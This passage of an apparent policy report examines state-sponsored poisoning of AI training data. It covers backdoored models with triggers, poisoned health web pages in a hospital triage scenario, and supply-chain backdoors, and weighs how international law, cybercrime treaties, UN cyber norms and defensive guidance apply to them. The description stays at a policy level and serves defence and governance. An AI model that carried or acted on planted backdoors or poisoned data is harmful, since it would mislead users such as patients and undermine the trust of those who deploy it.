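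This legal argument is weak, however, and White comes close to admitting it. He accepts that the Martens Clause produces no precise rules and does not solve the problems of attribution or enforcement. He also acknowledges the orthodox view that the clause belongs to the law of armed conflict and so does not apply in peacetime. A court would be very unlikely to condemn a peacetime poisoning operation based on the clause alone. His three tests would be more useful to diplomats drafting a new rule, because they give reasons for protecting a hospital's data before that of a tank-recognition system.

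### Once fighting has begun

The law is clearer in wartime. Armed forces must distinguish between military and civilian targets, must not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage, and must take precautions to reduce civilian harm. White argues that these rules cover a poisoning operation during an armed conflict, and that it may count as an attack if its planners can reasonably expect it to cause injury or damage, even if the harm comes later and through software.

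An army could therefore lawfully corrupt the enemy's library of tank images in many circumstances. It would find it much harder to justify poisoning a public medical dataset. A backdoor that made the enemy's targeting software mistake schools for barracks would be worse still, since the attackers would be arranging for civilians to die in the enemy's strikes. The army using the software would still have to follow the rules on distinction and precautions, even if someone else had corrupted the software.

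The difficult case is poison planted in peacetime that does its damage after war breaks out. In White's view, the later harm does not bring the earlier act under the law of armed conflict. If the attacker has to send a trigger, that wartime act would presumably fall under the law, but a trigger that occurs naturally, such as a place name, requires no further act. The Lieber Institute's 2025 essay on covert American poisoning proposes closing this gap voluntarily, by planning such operations within a framework based on the law of armed conflict. That would be better than no restraint, but each government would be judging its own secret operations.

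### What a victim may do in reply

A victim state can always respond with retorsion, meaning unfriendly but lawful acts such as expelling diplomats or imposing many kinds of sanctions. Retorsion does not require the other state to have broken the law. A victim that accuses the wrong country has made an embarrassing mistake but usually has not broken the law itself.

Countermeasures are more powerful. A wronged state might hack into the server that distributes a poisoned model and disable it, which could otherwise violate the host country's sovereignty. To justify this, the victim must show that the other state committed an unlawful act. The response must also be proportionate, stop short of force, and aim to make the other state comply with its obligations. The British and American positions on sovereignty make countermeasures harder to justify, because a country that cannot call an intrusion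 unlawful cannot take countermeasures against it unless the intrusion broke some other rule.

Mistakes are also more serious. CCDCOE says that a state that takes countermeasures against the wrong country itself commits an unlawful act, even if its attribution was reasonable at the time. Even with the best evidence imagined in the hospital case, a government that hacked back would have almost a one-in-four chance of acting on a false account, though in some of those scenarios the government it blamed would still be guilty.

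Poisoning the wrongdoer's data in return would be hard to defend as a countermeasure. The victim may target only the responsible state and should choose reversible measures where possible, but the effects of poisoned web pages would not be limited to that state or reversible.

The remaining option is the plea of necessity. A state can invoke it even if no other state has broken the law, which could help when nobody knows who poisoned the data. But it requires a grave and imminent peril to an essential interest and no other way of averting it. If a government learned that somebody was about to trigger a backdoor in the software that balances its power grid, it might have a case for disabling a foreign server. Kurosaki considers the plea narrow, contested and poorly suited to a compromise that is still dormant. In most such cases, the government could avert the harm by switching the model off.

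### Prosecuting the poisoner

Criminal law avoids the dispute over sovereignty because it deals with the individual attacker. Maras (2026), in *AI crime*, published by the UN's crime research institute, classes data poisoning as a cyberattack against AI. The main treaty, the Budapest Convention of 2001, obliges its parties to criminalize certain conduct in their own law. Article 4 covers intentionally damaging, deleting or altering computer data "without right" (Council of Europe, *Convention on Cybercrime*, 2025). The convention defines computer data broadly enough to include a training set, and Article 2 covers illegal access.

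A hacker who altered a developer's training files would clearly fall under both articles. An insider would probably fall under Article 4, since permission to edit files doesn't cover sabotaging them. But a country may choose to criminalise data interference only when it causes serious harm, and a prosecutor there might struggle to prove such harm from a backdoor that had never activated.

International law mostly does not forbid poisoning by publication. Someone who writes false medical advice on their own website has not altered anybody else's data, and neither has an artist who uses Nightshade on their own pictures. Article 5 does cover seriously hindering a computer system by "inputting" or "transmitting" data, which could apply to poison that wrecked a model, but a backdoored model usually runs normally. It is less clear whether the law forbids poisoning by supply. Article 6 bans distributing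 programs designed or adapted primarily to commit such crimes. A prosecutor could try to apply it to a coding model with a backdoor that downloads malware, but the defence would reply that the model's primary function is to write code.

The Council of Europe's cybercrime committee has been looking at the subject. The council's *Working group on artificial intelligence Terms of Reference* (2026) gave a group of officials until 31 October to prepare a study of AI and cybercrime, including offences against AI systems, with options for further action. The Convention on Cybercrime had 82 parties by July 2026, including the United States, Japan and Israel, according to the council's *Joining the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026). China and Russia are not parties. A second protocol would let investigators ask foreign registrars directly who registered a domain, which would help in the hospital case.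 By July, 52 states had signed it but only three had ratified it.

China and Russia have signed the newer UN Convention against Cybercrime, which the UN General Assembly adopted in December 2024. It includes similar offences of illegal access and interference with electronic data. *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026) reports that in December 2026 the convention had 96 signatories, not including the United States, but only three of the 40 ratifications it needs to take effect. The Dutch government's treaty record, *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* (Overheid.nl), lists the three as Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam. Azerbaijan has limited the data-interference offence to cases of serious harm.

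Russia wanted a much broader treaty than the convention on hacking and fraud that it got. Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against 'extremism'* recounts that Moscow proposed offences such as "subversion" and "discrediting the authorities". In July 2026 a senior official in the Russian Prosecutor General's office proposed adding definitions on AI and a longer list of crimes, according to RAPSI, a Russian legal news agency. A UN meeting in January 2027 will consider whether to negotiate a protocol. This would be an obvious place to propose an offence of poisoning by publication, but doing so could be dangerous. A government could use a vaguely worded ban on publishing material that corrupts AI models to prosecute its critics, whose articles also end up in training data.

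Neither convention does much about a government that orders the poisoning itself. The parties promise to pass criminal laws, investigate offences and help one another with evidence, but not to refrain from hacking one another. A government is very unlikely to prosecute its own intelligence officers for following orders, or to hand them over to the victim. The UN convention's duty to cooperate also covers only serious crimes, which are those with a maximum sentence of at least four years, according to Global Partners Digital's *UN Cyber Processes (AHC & UNCC)*.

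These treaties could still help against the contractors. The Budapest Convention requires states to ensure that companies can be held liable for crimes their managers commit for the company's benefit, so a victim could pursue the marketing firm in the hospital case without proving who its client was. If the firm's home government refused to help, the victim would have few ways to compel it. The UN convention lets parties take disputes about the treaty to the International Court of Justice, but parties can opt out, and all three states that have ratified it have done so.

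## What do existing cyber norms cover, and have states kept them?

UN members have endorsed eleven voluntary norms for how states should behave in cyberspace. Some are stricter than international law, so they might cover poisoning that the law does not prohibit. One very probably covers a backdoored model, but none clearly covers poisoned web pages. States have repeatedly broken the most important norm, which protects critical infrastructure. Narrower promises about commercial theft and financial data are somewhat better precedents.

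### How the eleven norms came about

Russia first proposed a UN resolution on information security in 1998. The General Assembly then gave most of the work to small groups of governmental experts, who could adopt a report only if they all agreed. The first group failed to agree in 2004, but a later one accepted in 2013 that international law applies to what states do with computers and networks. The next group, with experts from 20 states including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on the eleven norms in June 2015. The United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015) lists them.

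As Grigsby explained in *The 2015 GGE Report* (2015), the United States won the norms on critical infrastructure and on leaving other countries' computer emergency teams alone. Russia won a last-minute line about substantiating accusations against states. On 23 December 2015, the General Assembly called without a vote on all UN members to be guided by the GGE's report.

Some governments still dispute the result. *Unpacking the United Nations Open-Ended Working Group on ICT* (Dominioni and Persi Paoli, 2026), a study from the UN's disarmament research institute, records complaints from Iran and Cuba that a group of 20 could not speak for everyone. Russia, Cuba and Nicaragua have argued that voluntary norms don't work, and Russia added that they benefit only states with advanced cyber capabilities.

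The experts also stated that the norms are not meant to prohibit anything international law allows. Read strictly, this means the norms would not restrict poisoning by publication wherever it is lawful. But several norms go beyond what the law requires, such as the one encouraging states to have software flaws reported, and the strict reading would make those norms meaningless.

### Which norms apply to poisoned data?

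Four of the norms bear most directly on a poisoning attack. Applied to the three routes, they come out roughly like this:

| Norm | Poisoning by intrusion | Poisoning by publication | Poisoning by supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| (c) Do not knowingly let others use your territory for internationally wrongful acts | Applies if the break-in is unlawful and the host government knows of it | Rarely applies, because publishing a page is usually lawful | Rarely applies before someone uses the backdoor |
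| (f) Do not damage or impair critical infrastructure in breach of your legal obligations | Applies once a service suffers | Applies only if the harm is grave enough to be unlawful | Applies only if the harm is grave enough to be unlawful |
| (h) Respond when another state asks for help with an attack on its critical infrastructure | Applies | Applies | Applies |
| (i) Protect supply chains and seek to prevent harmful hidden functions | Applies if the intruder plants a backdoor in a product | Doubtful | Applies to a backdoored model, and arguably to a dataset |

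Norm (f) may not protect the hospital whose model underrates heart attacks, because each state decides for itself what counts as critical infrastructure. In 2021 another group of UN experts wrote guidance on each norm that named health care, energy, water, finance and elections as examples, but national lists differ. Grigsby found that the United States listed sixteen sectors and Germany nine, and that the American list was broad enough to include film studios. Interface's think-tank study *Assessing Irresponsibility in Cyber Operations* (2025) notes that German law classes only some hospitals as critical for cybersecurity. An attacker could therefore poison the model of a small hospital that German law leaves out and still claim to have followed the norm.

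A government could designate a large AI developer or a public dataset as critical infrastructure, which it would then be expected to protect under norm (g). Publishing the designation would notify other states that the developer or dataset was off limits, but many governments don't publish theirs. Even with a published designation, norm (f) concerns damage and impairment, and a dormant backdoor has not yet caused either.

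Norm (c) covers only internationally wrongful acts, which leaves the same gap as the legal duty behind it. But the 2021 experts added a useful procedure. A victim should notify the country that an attack comes from, and that country should acknowledge the notice. Acknowledging it does not mean accepting that it is accurate. The country should then take reasonable steps to help, though nobody expects it to monitor everything on its networks.

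Norm (h) may be the most practical of the four, because the victim can invoke it without knowing who is responsible. The hospital's government could ask the country hosting the 30 health-advice sites to preserve their registration records and take down the pages, but it might wait a long time for an answer. Grigsby reported that requests between national emergency teams could go unanswered for days, and that many contacts in an older network for cybercrime didn't answer the phone.

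### Is a backdoored model a "harmful hidden function"?

Norm (i) asks states to take reasonable steps to protect the supply chain, so that users can trust the security of information technology products. It also asks them to seek to prevent "the use of harmful hidden functions".

There is a strong case that this norm covers a backdoored model, because the backdoor is harmful and stays hidden until the trigger appears. The 2021 experts wrote of hidden functions "including backdoors", and suggested that states prohibit anyone from introducing them into products. A coding model that a ministry downloads is a software product in the ordinary sense. The norm would also cover direct edits to a model's neurons.

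A sceptic could argue that norm (i) does not cover backdoors in AI models, because the 2015 experts were probably thinking of code written into a program or a chip, whereas a model's backdoor is a learned tendency and may work only some of the time. The norm also recommends that states try to prevent hidden functions, but does not explicitly prohibit planting them. During the UN talks of 2021 to 2025, China proposed that technology suppliers should refrain from installing backdoors to take users' data or control their systems, and South Africa proposed a norm against attacks on AI systems. Neither proposal won consensus, but the fact that they were made suggests that the two states did not think norm (i) already covered these problems.

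These objections don't seem strong enough to exclude models. Sabotage counts even if it is unreliable, and a government that plants backdoors is not seeking to prevent their use. States also often propose new wording for conduct that existing rules already cover, to clarify the rule or embarrass a rival.

Datasets are a harder case because a dataset doesn't do anything until someone trains a model on it. The best argument for including them is that the norm is meant to protect the supply chain. A package of 80,000 coding examples offered to developers is a component of whatever they build with it, so poisoning it damages the integrity of the supply chain much as a faulty part would.

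That argument does not extend to the hospital's 400 web pages, because the developer collected them without their publisher supplying anything. Treating every web page as part of the technology supply chain would turn norm (i) into a rule about publishing, and under norm (e), states should respect freedom of expression online. A political slant also fits norm (i) poorly, since anyone who asks the model about the right subject will see it.

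### What states said about training data in 2025

Training data came up in a UN working group that was open to all member states and met from 2021 to 2025. *Existing and potential threats* (Persi Paoli, Rafiq and Igwe, 2026) describes how the talks turned to AI after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Some delegates worried about attackers using chatbots to write malware, and others about the security of AI systems. Germany and Australia were concerned about bias in training data. Some states, including China and Russia, thought the discussion was straying into the work of other UN bodies.

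In paragraph 26 of the United Nations' *Final report of the open-ended working group* (2025, A/80/257), states stressed the need for the safety and security of AI systems and of "the data used to train AI models". The group adopted the report by consensus on 11 July 2025, so a diplomat who wanted to put poisoning on an agenda could quote that line to any government.

Paragraph 26 would not help the diplomat much more. It is in the chapter on threats, among passages on malware and quantum computing, and is not a norm. It contains no call for states to refrain from anything. It also doesn't distinguish poisoned training data from stolen or leaked data, which also count as security problems. The chapter's only recommendation is that states continue their discussions.

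Paragraph 36, in the chapter on norms, leaves room for something stronger. In it, states reaffirmed that they could develop additional norms over time, and agreed that they could do so while putting the existing ones into practice. This wording hides a long-running disagreement. According to Dominioni and Persi Paoli, most participating states want to concentrate on the eleven norms, while Russia, Iran, Cuba and a few others want new rules and preferably a binding treaty. A Western government that proposed a norm on training data would therefore weaken its own side's argument that the existing list is enough, and Russia might support the proposal for that reason.

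Global Partners Digital's *The OEWG ends and a new UN cybersecurity permanent mechanism is born* (2025), a civil-society critique, suggests that the final text may have been the lowest common denominator. It criticizes the chair for removing earlier consensus language on international law to get agreement. The wording on training data stayed in through the same negotiation, so no government can have objected to it very strongly. This gives the Global Mechanism, the permanent forum that has taken over the talks, a modest starting point.

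### Have states kept the norms?

The norm on critical infrastructure did not prevent attacks on Ukraine's power grid. On 23 December 2015, the day the General Assembly endorsed the norm, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in western Ukraine for several hours. A second attack blacked out part of Kyiv a year later. Russia's expert had agreed to the norms six months before the first blackout, but US prosecutors blamed both attacks on Russian military intelligence officers in the indictment that also covered NotPetya.

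Russia denied involvement, though it could have argued that there was already fighting in eastern Ukraine and that the laws of war sometimes permit attacks on power supplies. Mandiant, an American security company, reported that the same unit caused another Ukrainian outage in October 2022, during a wave of missile strikes. The EU and Britain blame a different Russian agency for the December 2025 attack on Polish energy infrastructure, which was not part of any declared or acknowledged war with Poland.

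Intrusions that have not yet damaged anything are harder to judge. In February 2024 American agencies warned that a Chinese state-backed group called Volt Typhoon had entered the networks of communications, energy, transport and water organisations, and had kept access to some of them for at least five years. The agencies believed it was preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis, which China denies. In 2019 the *New York Times* reported that the United States was placing malware inside Russia's power grid.

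Neither operation, as described, stopped a service from working, so neither clearly broke norm (f). Interface nevertheless considers preparing to disrupt civilian services irresponsible, and lists it among seven "red flags" that should provoke a firm response. A state that hid a backdoor in a power company's AI model would be acting much as Volt Typhoon did, and until it triggered the backdoor, it could also claim that it had not disrupted any service.

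Critics conclude from this record that the norms have failed. Interface argues that they are too vague to guide the people who plan cyber operations and that states often break them without consequences. Defenders usually reply that even when the norms do not prevent an attack, they give governments an agreed standard for judging one another. In the 2025 report, UN members similarly described the norms as a way for the international community to assess what states do.

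The best example is the July 2022 cyberattack that took many of Albania's online government services offline. Albania blamed Iran and broke off diplomatic relations that September. The United States accused Iran of disregarding the norm against damaging critical infrastructure, and two days later it sanctioned Iran's intelligence ministry. Iran denied responsibility. The norm didn't protect Albania, but the United States could cite it to argue that Iran had gone beyond routine spying.

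The defence is right but incomplete. There is little sign that the norms have stopped a government determined to attack, though nobody can count the operations that officials considered and dropped. The norms have been more useful for accusing attackers afterwards, but that is of little use to a victim who doesn't know about the poisoning. Albania knew at once that it had been attacked, whereas the doctors in the hospital case took a year to notice a pattern.

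### The US-China pledge on commercial theft

On 25 September 2015, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping made a much narrower promise that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" for commercial advantage. They also agreed to answer requests for help with cybercrime investigations and to set up two high-level working groups and a hotline. The pledge did not cover spying for national security, which both governments intended to continue. The United States had been preparing sanctions on Chinese companies and individuals over commercial hacking, and according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Top Five Cyber Policy Developments 2015*, the threat seemed to have worked.

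Chinese hacking of Western companies fell steeply. FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) examined 72 groups that the American security company suspected of operating from China or serving Chinese state interests. SecurityWeek's report on the study gave a total of 262 successful attacks since early 2013, 182 of which affected American organisations. FireEye documented more than 70 intrusions in April 2014 but fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) put the fall at 90% over two years and reported that American security executives and government advisers said China seemed to be keeping its word.

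The decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge, so the pledge can't have started it. FireEye noticed a further drop just before Xi's visit to Washington. The company suspected a combination of causes. Xi was bringing the army's scattered hacking units under central control and punishing officers who used state resources for their own purposes. The Strategist, an Australian policy site, suggests that some of the commercial theft may have been moonlighting by army units, in which case Xi had his own reasons to stop it. The United States had also indicted five Chinese officers in May 2014, and in April 2015 Obama authorised sanctions for serious cyberattacks.

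The fall may also have been smaller than the figures suggest. FireEye could count only the intrusions it detected, mostly through its customers and investigations, and more careful hackers would have been harder to spot. It still saw 13 groups breaking into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan after the pledge. Some of the hacking may also have moved to other targets. The Council on Foreign Relations' *US-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later* cites a report by Kaspersky, a Russian security company, that Chinese hacking of Russia's defence, nuclear and aviation industries nearly tripled in the first seven months of 2016.

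There is also little evidence that China's leaders came to see commercial theft as wrong. The Cipher Brief's *The U.S.-China Cyber Agreement* argues that the American distinction between private companies and the state made little sense to a government that controls much of its economy. China also gave up little by promising to stop something it had never admitted doing.

The US soon began accusing China again. In March 2018 the US Trade Representative reported that Chinese cyber theft was continuing. CNAS (2018), an American think tank, replied the next month that there was "fairly limited evidence" of intrusions that blatantly broke the pledge's terms. That December, US prosecutors charged two Chinese men with conducting a long hacking campaign against technology companies on behalf of China's Ministry of State Security, and American officials said openly that China had violated its commitment.

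The wording made such disputes hard to settle because an accuser had to show why the thief wanted the information. The Diplomat's *Evaluating the US-China Cybersecurity Agreement, Part 1* (2017) gives the example of stolen research on health care or energy, which could earn a company money and also strengthen the country's security. Mussington (2015), in *The Missing Compliance Framework in the 2015 U.S.-China Cybersecurity Agreement*, noted within two months of the pledge that it had no verification mechanism.

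A promise not to break in and alter another country's training data would largely avoid disputes over purpose, because nobody has an innocent reason to do that. But a promise not to publish poisoned data would be even more vulnerable to such disputes than the 2015 pledge, because often only the author's intention distinguishes a poisoned page from a bad one.

The pledge spread after two governments had agreed on it, which they found easier than starting with a larger group. China made similar agreements with Britain a month after the original pledge and with Australia in April 2017. The G20, a group of large economies that includes Russia, accepted the principle in November 2015. The United States never proposed it to the UN experts who wrote the 2015 norms, probably because it expected China and Russia to block it, according to The Diplomat.

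### The proposal to protect financial data

The closest parallel to a promise about training data comes from banking. In March 2017, Tim Maurer, Ariel Levite and George Perkovich of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published *Toward a Global Norm Against Manipulating the Integrity of Financial Data*. The paper proposed that G20 governments promise not to corrupt the data or algorithms of financial institutions, wherever these were stored, and not to knowingly support anyone who did. If such an attack came from a government's territory, that government would also respond promptly to other governments' requests for help.

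Like a ban on poisoning, this would protect the integrity of data, meaning that nobody has improperly altered it. It would not protect the data's secrecy, so intelligence agencies could still read bank records. Including algorithms is also useful because similar wording could cover a finished AI model as well as the data used to train it.

The Carnegie researchers argued that governments were already showing restraint. Before invading Iraq in 2003, the United States considered a cyberattack to freeze Saddam Hussein's bank accounts, but dropped the plan, partly because it feared disrupting banks elsewhere. In 2013, a White House review panel recommended that governments not use cyberattacks to change the amounts in financial accounts. A country that made people doubt bank balances could easily damage its own large banks.

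The G20 did not adopt the proposed promise or any other commitment to restraint. Its finance ministers and central bankers, meeting in Baden-Baden, Germany, the same month, warned that cyberattacks could undermine confidence and endanger financial stability. They promised to make financial services more resilient and asked the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates regulators, to survey existing rules. The board later developed a useful common vocabulary for cyber incidents and a standard approach to reporting them.

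Restraint seems to have held best among states that depend on international banking. There is no well-known case of one large economy secretly changing balances in another's banks. North Korea, by contrast, is largely excluded from the system by sanctions, and in 2016 hackers working for it used fraudulent payment orders to steal 81 million dollars from Bangladesh's central bank and altered the bank's records to hide the theft. A US indictment alleges similar attacks on banks in several other countries up to 2019.

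Attackers may also feel freer to target a country that is isolated from others. In June 2025 a group called Predatory Sparrow, which many researchers link to Israel, said it had destroyed data at Iran's Bank Sepah. Because sanctions isolate Iranian banks, the damage was less likely to spread to banks in other countries.

### Do states depend on training data in the same way?

States have only partly kept existing cyber norms. Developers in rival countries use much of the same public data, so a state that corrupted Wikipedia or Common Crawl badly enough would probably hurt its own companies, as it would by corrupting a payment system.

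But leaving the shared pool of training data is far easier than leaving the banking system. Money is useful only because other people accept it. A developer can block a suspect domain, buy licensed text or train on material generated by its own models, and still have a product to sell.

Corruption is also easier to recognise in bank records than in training data. A bank knows what each balance should be, and other banks have records of the same payments, but a web page about chest pain has no correct value to compare it with. The public would probably react differently too. If people learned that a state was altering bank balances, customers of many banks might withdraw their money, whereas users who learned that one model was poisoned might only switch to a competitor.

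Mutual dependence therefore gives states a fairly good reason not to poison the most widely shared resources, at least where the damage would be widespread. It gives them much less reason to spare a rival's private fine-tuning data or to avoid planting a narrow backdoor. Countries without large AI developers have less of an industry to lose, like North Korea in banking, but their hospitals and ministries may rely entirely on foreign models.

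### The public core of the internet

A third proposal came in November 2017 from the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace, a group of former officials and other experts. The commission called for a norm to protect the internet's "public core", which it defined as the systems that route data, translate domain names into addresses and verify identities, along with the physical cables. Under the norm, neither states nor anyone else should intentionally and substantially damage the core's general availability or integrity. The Paris Call, a French-led declaration of 2018, adopted the idea. The United States joined in 2021, but Russia and China have not.

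In 2021, the UN experts named the technical infrastructure essential to the internet as an example of critical infrastructure under norm (f), rather than adding a twelfth norm for the public core. India, the Netherlands and Canada pressed the subject in the later working group, and its 2025 report expresses concern about threats to the internet's integrity and about undersea cables. Supporters thus got much of what they wanted by interpreting an existing norm, without having to win the argument over adding new ones.

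It is hard to tell whether this norm has changed anybody's behaviour. In 2019 security researchers at Cisco described a state-backed campaign that had tampered with domain-name records to steal passwords from at least 40 organisations in 13 countries. The hackers had also broken into companies that help to run the domain-name system. Yet the wider internet continued to work, so the hackers could have argued that the damage was not "substantial". No state has tried to bring down the entire system, but most would have held back even without a norm, because every state uses it.

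The public-core norm as it stands would not protect training data, because it covers the systems that carry web pages, not the pages' content. Someone who buys an expired domain and fills it with poisoned pages is using the domain-name system as intended. The norm's threshold of substantial damage would also be a problem, because adding 400 poisoned pages to Common Crawl would leave well over 99.99% of the archive intact.

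### When restraint worked best

The evidence comes from only a few cases, and it is unclear in all of them how much the promise itself contributed. Still, governments showed the most restraint when they had their own reasons for it. Xi wanted control over the army's hackers, and countries with large banks wanted people to trust bank records. Outside pressure probably helped too. The United States had indicted Chinese officers and was threatening sanctions before it asked for the 2015 pledge, whereas the states that agreed to the eleven norms set no penalty for breaking them.

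The narrower proposals also benefited from not asking intelligence agencies to stop spying. A promise about training data could likewise let agencies copy a rival's data but not change it. The prohibited act should also be easy to describe. Governments can argue for years about what counts as critical infrastructure, but they have little room to argue about whether somebody broke into a developer's network and altered its files.

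Training data compares worst on measurement. FireEye's figures were incomplete, but they gave both governments and the public some idea of whether Chinese hackers were hacking less. No company publishes a comparable count of poisoned datasets. If two governments promised to stop poisoning each other's data and then heard of no incidents for a year, neither could tell whether the other had kept its promise or had hidden the poison well.

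## What do governments already do together to protect training data?

Governments can protect training data without getting rivals to promise restraint or checking whether they have kept that promise. Allied cyber agencies have made more progress on protection than diplomats have on restraint. The agencies' advice works best for data that a developer already holds, but they admit that they have no reliable way to check data collected from the open web.

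### Joint advice

The main document is *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with the FBI, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and the national cyber security centres of Britain, Australia and New Zealand. CISA recommended it to defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure in a notice on 22 May 2025, *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released*. The advice is voluntary, and most of it is for organisations that use AI rather than the few companies that build the largest models.

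The agencies ask anyone who holds training data to record where it came from and every later change, in a signed database that lets people add entries but not alter old ones. They recommend hashes (digital fingerprints of the data) to reveal tampering, and digital signatures to show who approved each version. They also suggest that buyers consider asking suppliers to certify that their datasets and models are free of data known to be compromised.

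The agencies' advice on web data depends on who curated it. The maintainer of a list of web addresses, such as the image dataset LAION, should publish a hash for each item, and users should discard any item that no longer matches its hash. Wikipedia could copy its pages in a random order, or freeze edits long enough for volunteers to review them, so that an attacker can't slip in a change just before a snapshot. But a general web crawl has no trusted curator and no original version to compare it with. The agencies advise organisations that can't check a crawl themselves not to use one until someone builds a better system of trust. A company that trains large language models can hardly follow that advice, because most of its data is web pages.

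Some of the agencies' other suggestions would not stop a capable state. One is to trust an item only if it appears on many websites. A simple count would accept the Pravda network's mass-copied articles and reject a genuine report on one small Uyghur site. Another is to add clean data until it outnumbers the poison. Souly and colleagues' findings undercut this advice five months later, at least for simple backdoors. The agencies also suggest that a sudden change in performance is more likely to mean an attack than a gradual one. But a backdoor planted in pre-training is there from the model's first day, so monitoring would show no change.

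A larger group published a successor on 6 March 2026. NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* is the New Zealand edition of the guide, which began in Australia and also has the backing of agencies from Britain, Canada, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's summary of the changes, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), lists new advice on quarantining outside data and testing it before use. The guide also recommends an "AI bill of materials", an inventory of an AI system's components, and a plan for responding to supply-chain incidents.

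The new guide overstates the evidence when it cites the joint work on AI data security as having "confirmed" that adversaries are already poisoning training data. The joint 2025 document warns that malicious actors use poisoning, but its detailed examples come from research, and it identifies no attack by a state.

Joint work continued through 2026, but on other subjects. On 1 May, American, Australian, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies issued advice on AI agents, according to A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASDs ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* (2026). NCSC-NZ's *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action* records that in June the heads of the five countries' cyber agencies called for preparation against cyber risks driven by frontier AI.

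### What a hash can prove

A toy example shows how a hash works. Suppose a dataset contains a single word, "urgent", as the correct label for a letter about chest pain. Number the letters from a = 1 to z = 26, multiply each by its place in the word, and add the results:

21×1 + 18×2 + 7×3 + 5×4 + 14×5 + 20×6 = 288

The curator, Ana, publishes 288 alongside the file. If someone changes the label to "routine", anyone who repeats the sum will get 355 and know the file has changed. This toy hash is easy to cheat, because many other words add up to 288. A real hash such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 64-character code, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same code.

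An attacker who controls the download site could replace the published 288 with 355 as well. Ana can guard against this by signing the hash with a secret key. Anyone can check her signature using a matching public key, but only someone with the secret key can produce it.

A signed record extends this to a series of changes. Ana's first entry gives the hash 288. A week later her colleague Ben changes the label, and his entry gives 355 and his own signature. If each entry also contains a hash of the previous one, nobody can later remove Ben's entry without breaking the chain. An investigator who finds the wrong label can see when it changed and whose key was used to sign the change, although someone may have stolen the key.

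Now suppose that Ana copied the word "routine" from one of the hospital case's 30 poisoned health sites. She publishes 355, every download matches it, and her signature is genuine. The record correctly shows that nobody has altered the file since she published it, but the file was poisoned from the start. NCSC-NZ notes that hashes and signatures verify data only against its source and do not cover changes made before publication.

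More detailed provenance has a similar limit. Content Credentials, a system that attaches signed information about an image's origin and edits, can show that a certain camera took a picture or that a certain program altered it. The NSA and its partners accept that this information alone cannot establish whether the content is true.

Hashes also flag many harmless changes. A new advertisement or a corrected typo changes a web page's hash, so a developer who discarded every changed page would lose a lot of harmless text. Hashes work much better for fixed files. They would stop the expired-domain attack on image datasets if the maintainer recorded the hashes while the pictures were still genuine.

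### Laws and standards

The European Union has gone beyond voluntary advice. Article 15 of its AI Act will require "high-risk" AI systems to withstand attempts to manipulate them. Where appropriate, providers will have to take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and attacks on the pre-trained models their systems use.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amending regulation, which Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* dates to 24 July 2026. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in listed fields such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

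The hospital's model would count as high-risk because the Act's list includes emergency patient triage. Its supplier would have to consider poisoning, and could reasonably test pairs of letters or scan the model for backdoors. But the supplier built on another company's model and probably never saw the web pages that poisoned it. Article 15 therefore affects web-scale data only indirectly, through whatever questions the supplier asks the original developer. The Act also exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and these systems are some of the most likely targets for a state.

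A separate part of the Act applies directly to developers of general-purpose models, including large language models. Since August 2025 they have had to publish a summary of their training content and tell companies that build on their models where the data came from. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess serious risks and protect the models from cyberattacks. These rules cover web-scale pre-training data, but none explicitly requires developers to search it for poison. Under the Commission's template for the public summary, larger developers need to list only the top tenth of the domains they scraped, by amount of content, so 30 small health sites would probably not appear.

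Technical standards are supposed to turn these general duties into concrete procedures. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that the EU delayed the high-risk rules partly so that companies would have standards to follow. The Commission has asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to cover cybersecurity in the standards. Once the EU formally recognises a standard, regulators will presume that a company following it complies with the requirements it covers.

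ETSI, another European standards body, published a baseline for AI security in April 2025, drawing on a British code of practice. Under its rule for web data, developers should record the address of each public page they collect and the date they collected it, so that they can check later whether a reported poisoning attack affected them. ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, also has a control on data provenance, but leaves each organisation to design its own process. Both are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. The ETSI rule would let a developer find out quickly whether the 400 pages were in a model's training data, but it would not keep them out.

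### Who would take a report?

Suppose a Canadian laboratory discovers the 400 pages while testing a different model. It could warn Common Crawl and any developer it knows, and Canada's cyber centre could contact its partners abroad. But no international body appears to have the specific job of collecting reports of poisoned training data and warning developers in other countries.

The United States has a new clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, but the order creating it does not mention training data or foreign partners. President Trump ordered the clearinghouse on 2 June 2026 in *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order directs the Treasury and other agencies to work with companies to find and confirm vulnerabilities and distribute patches. The White House (2026) launched the clearinghouse in July under the name Gold Eagle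 and described it as a partnership with American critical infrastructure companies and open-source software developers.

Gold Eagle is also separate from the channels for reporting an attack in progress, according to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), a guide by the law firm Wiley Rein. Experts told Geller (2026, *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*) that the government had oversold the programme, but that it could help organisations decide what to fix first. CISA, which helps run Gold Eagle and co-wrote the 2025 guidance, was missing from a new White House AI task force in November, according to Geller (2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force*).

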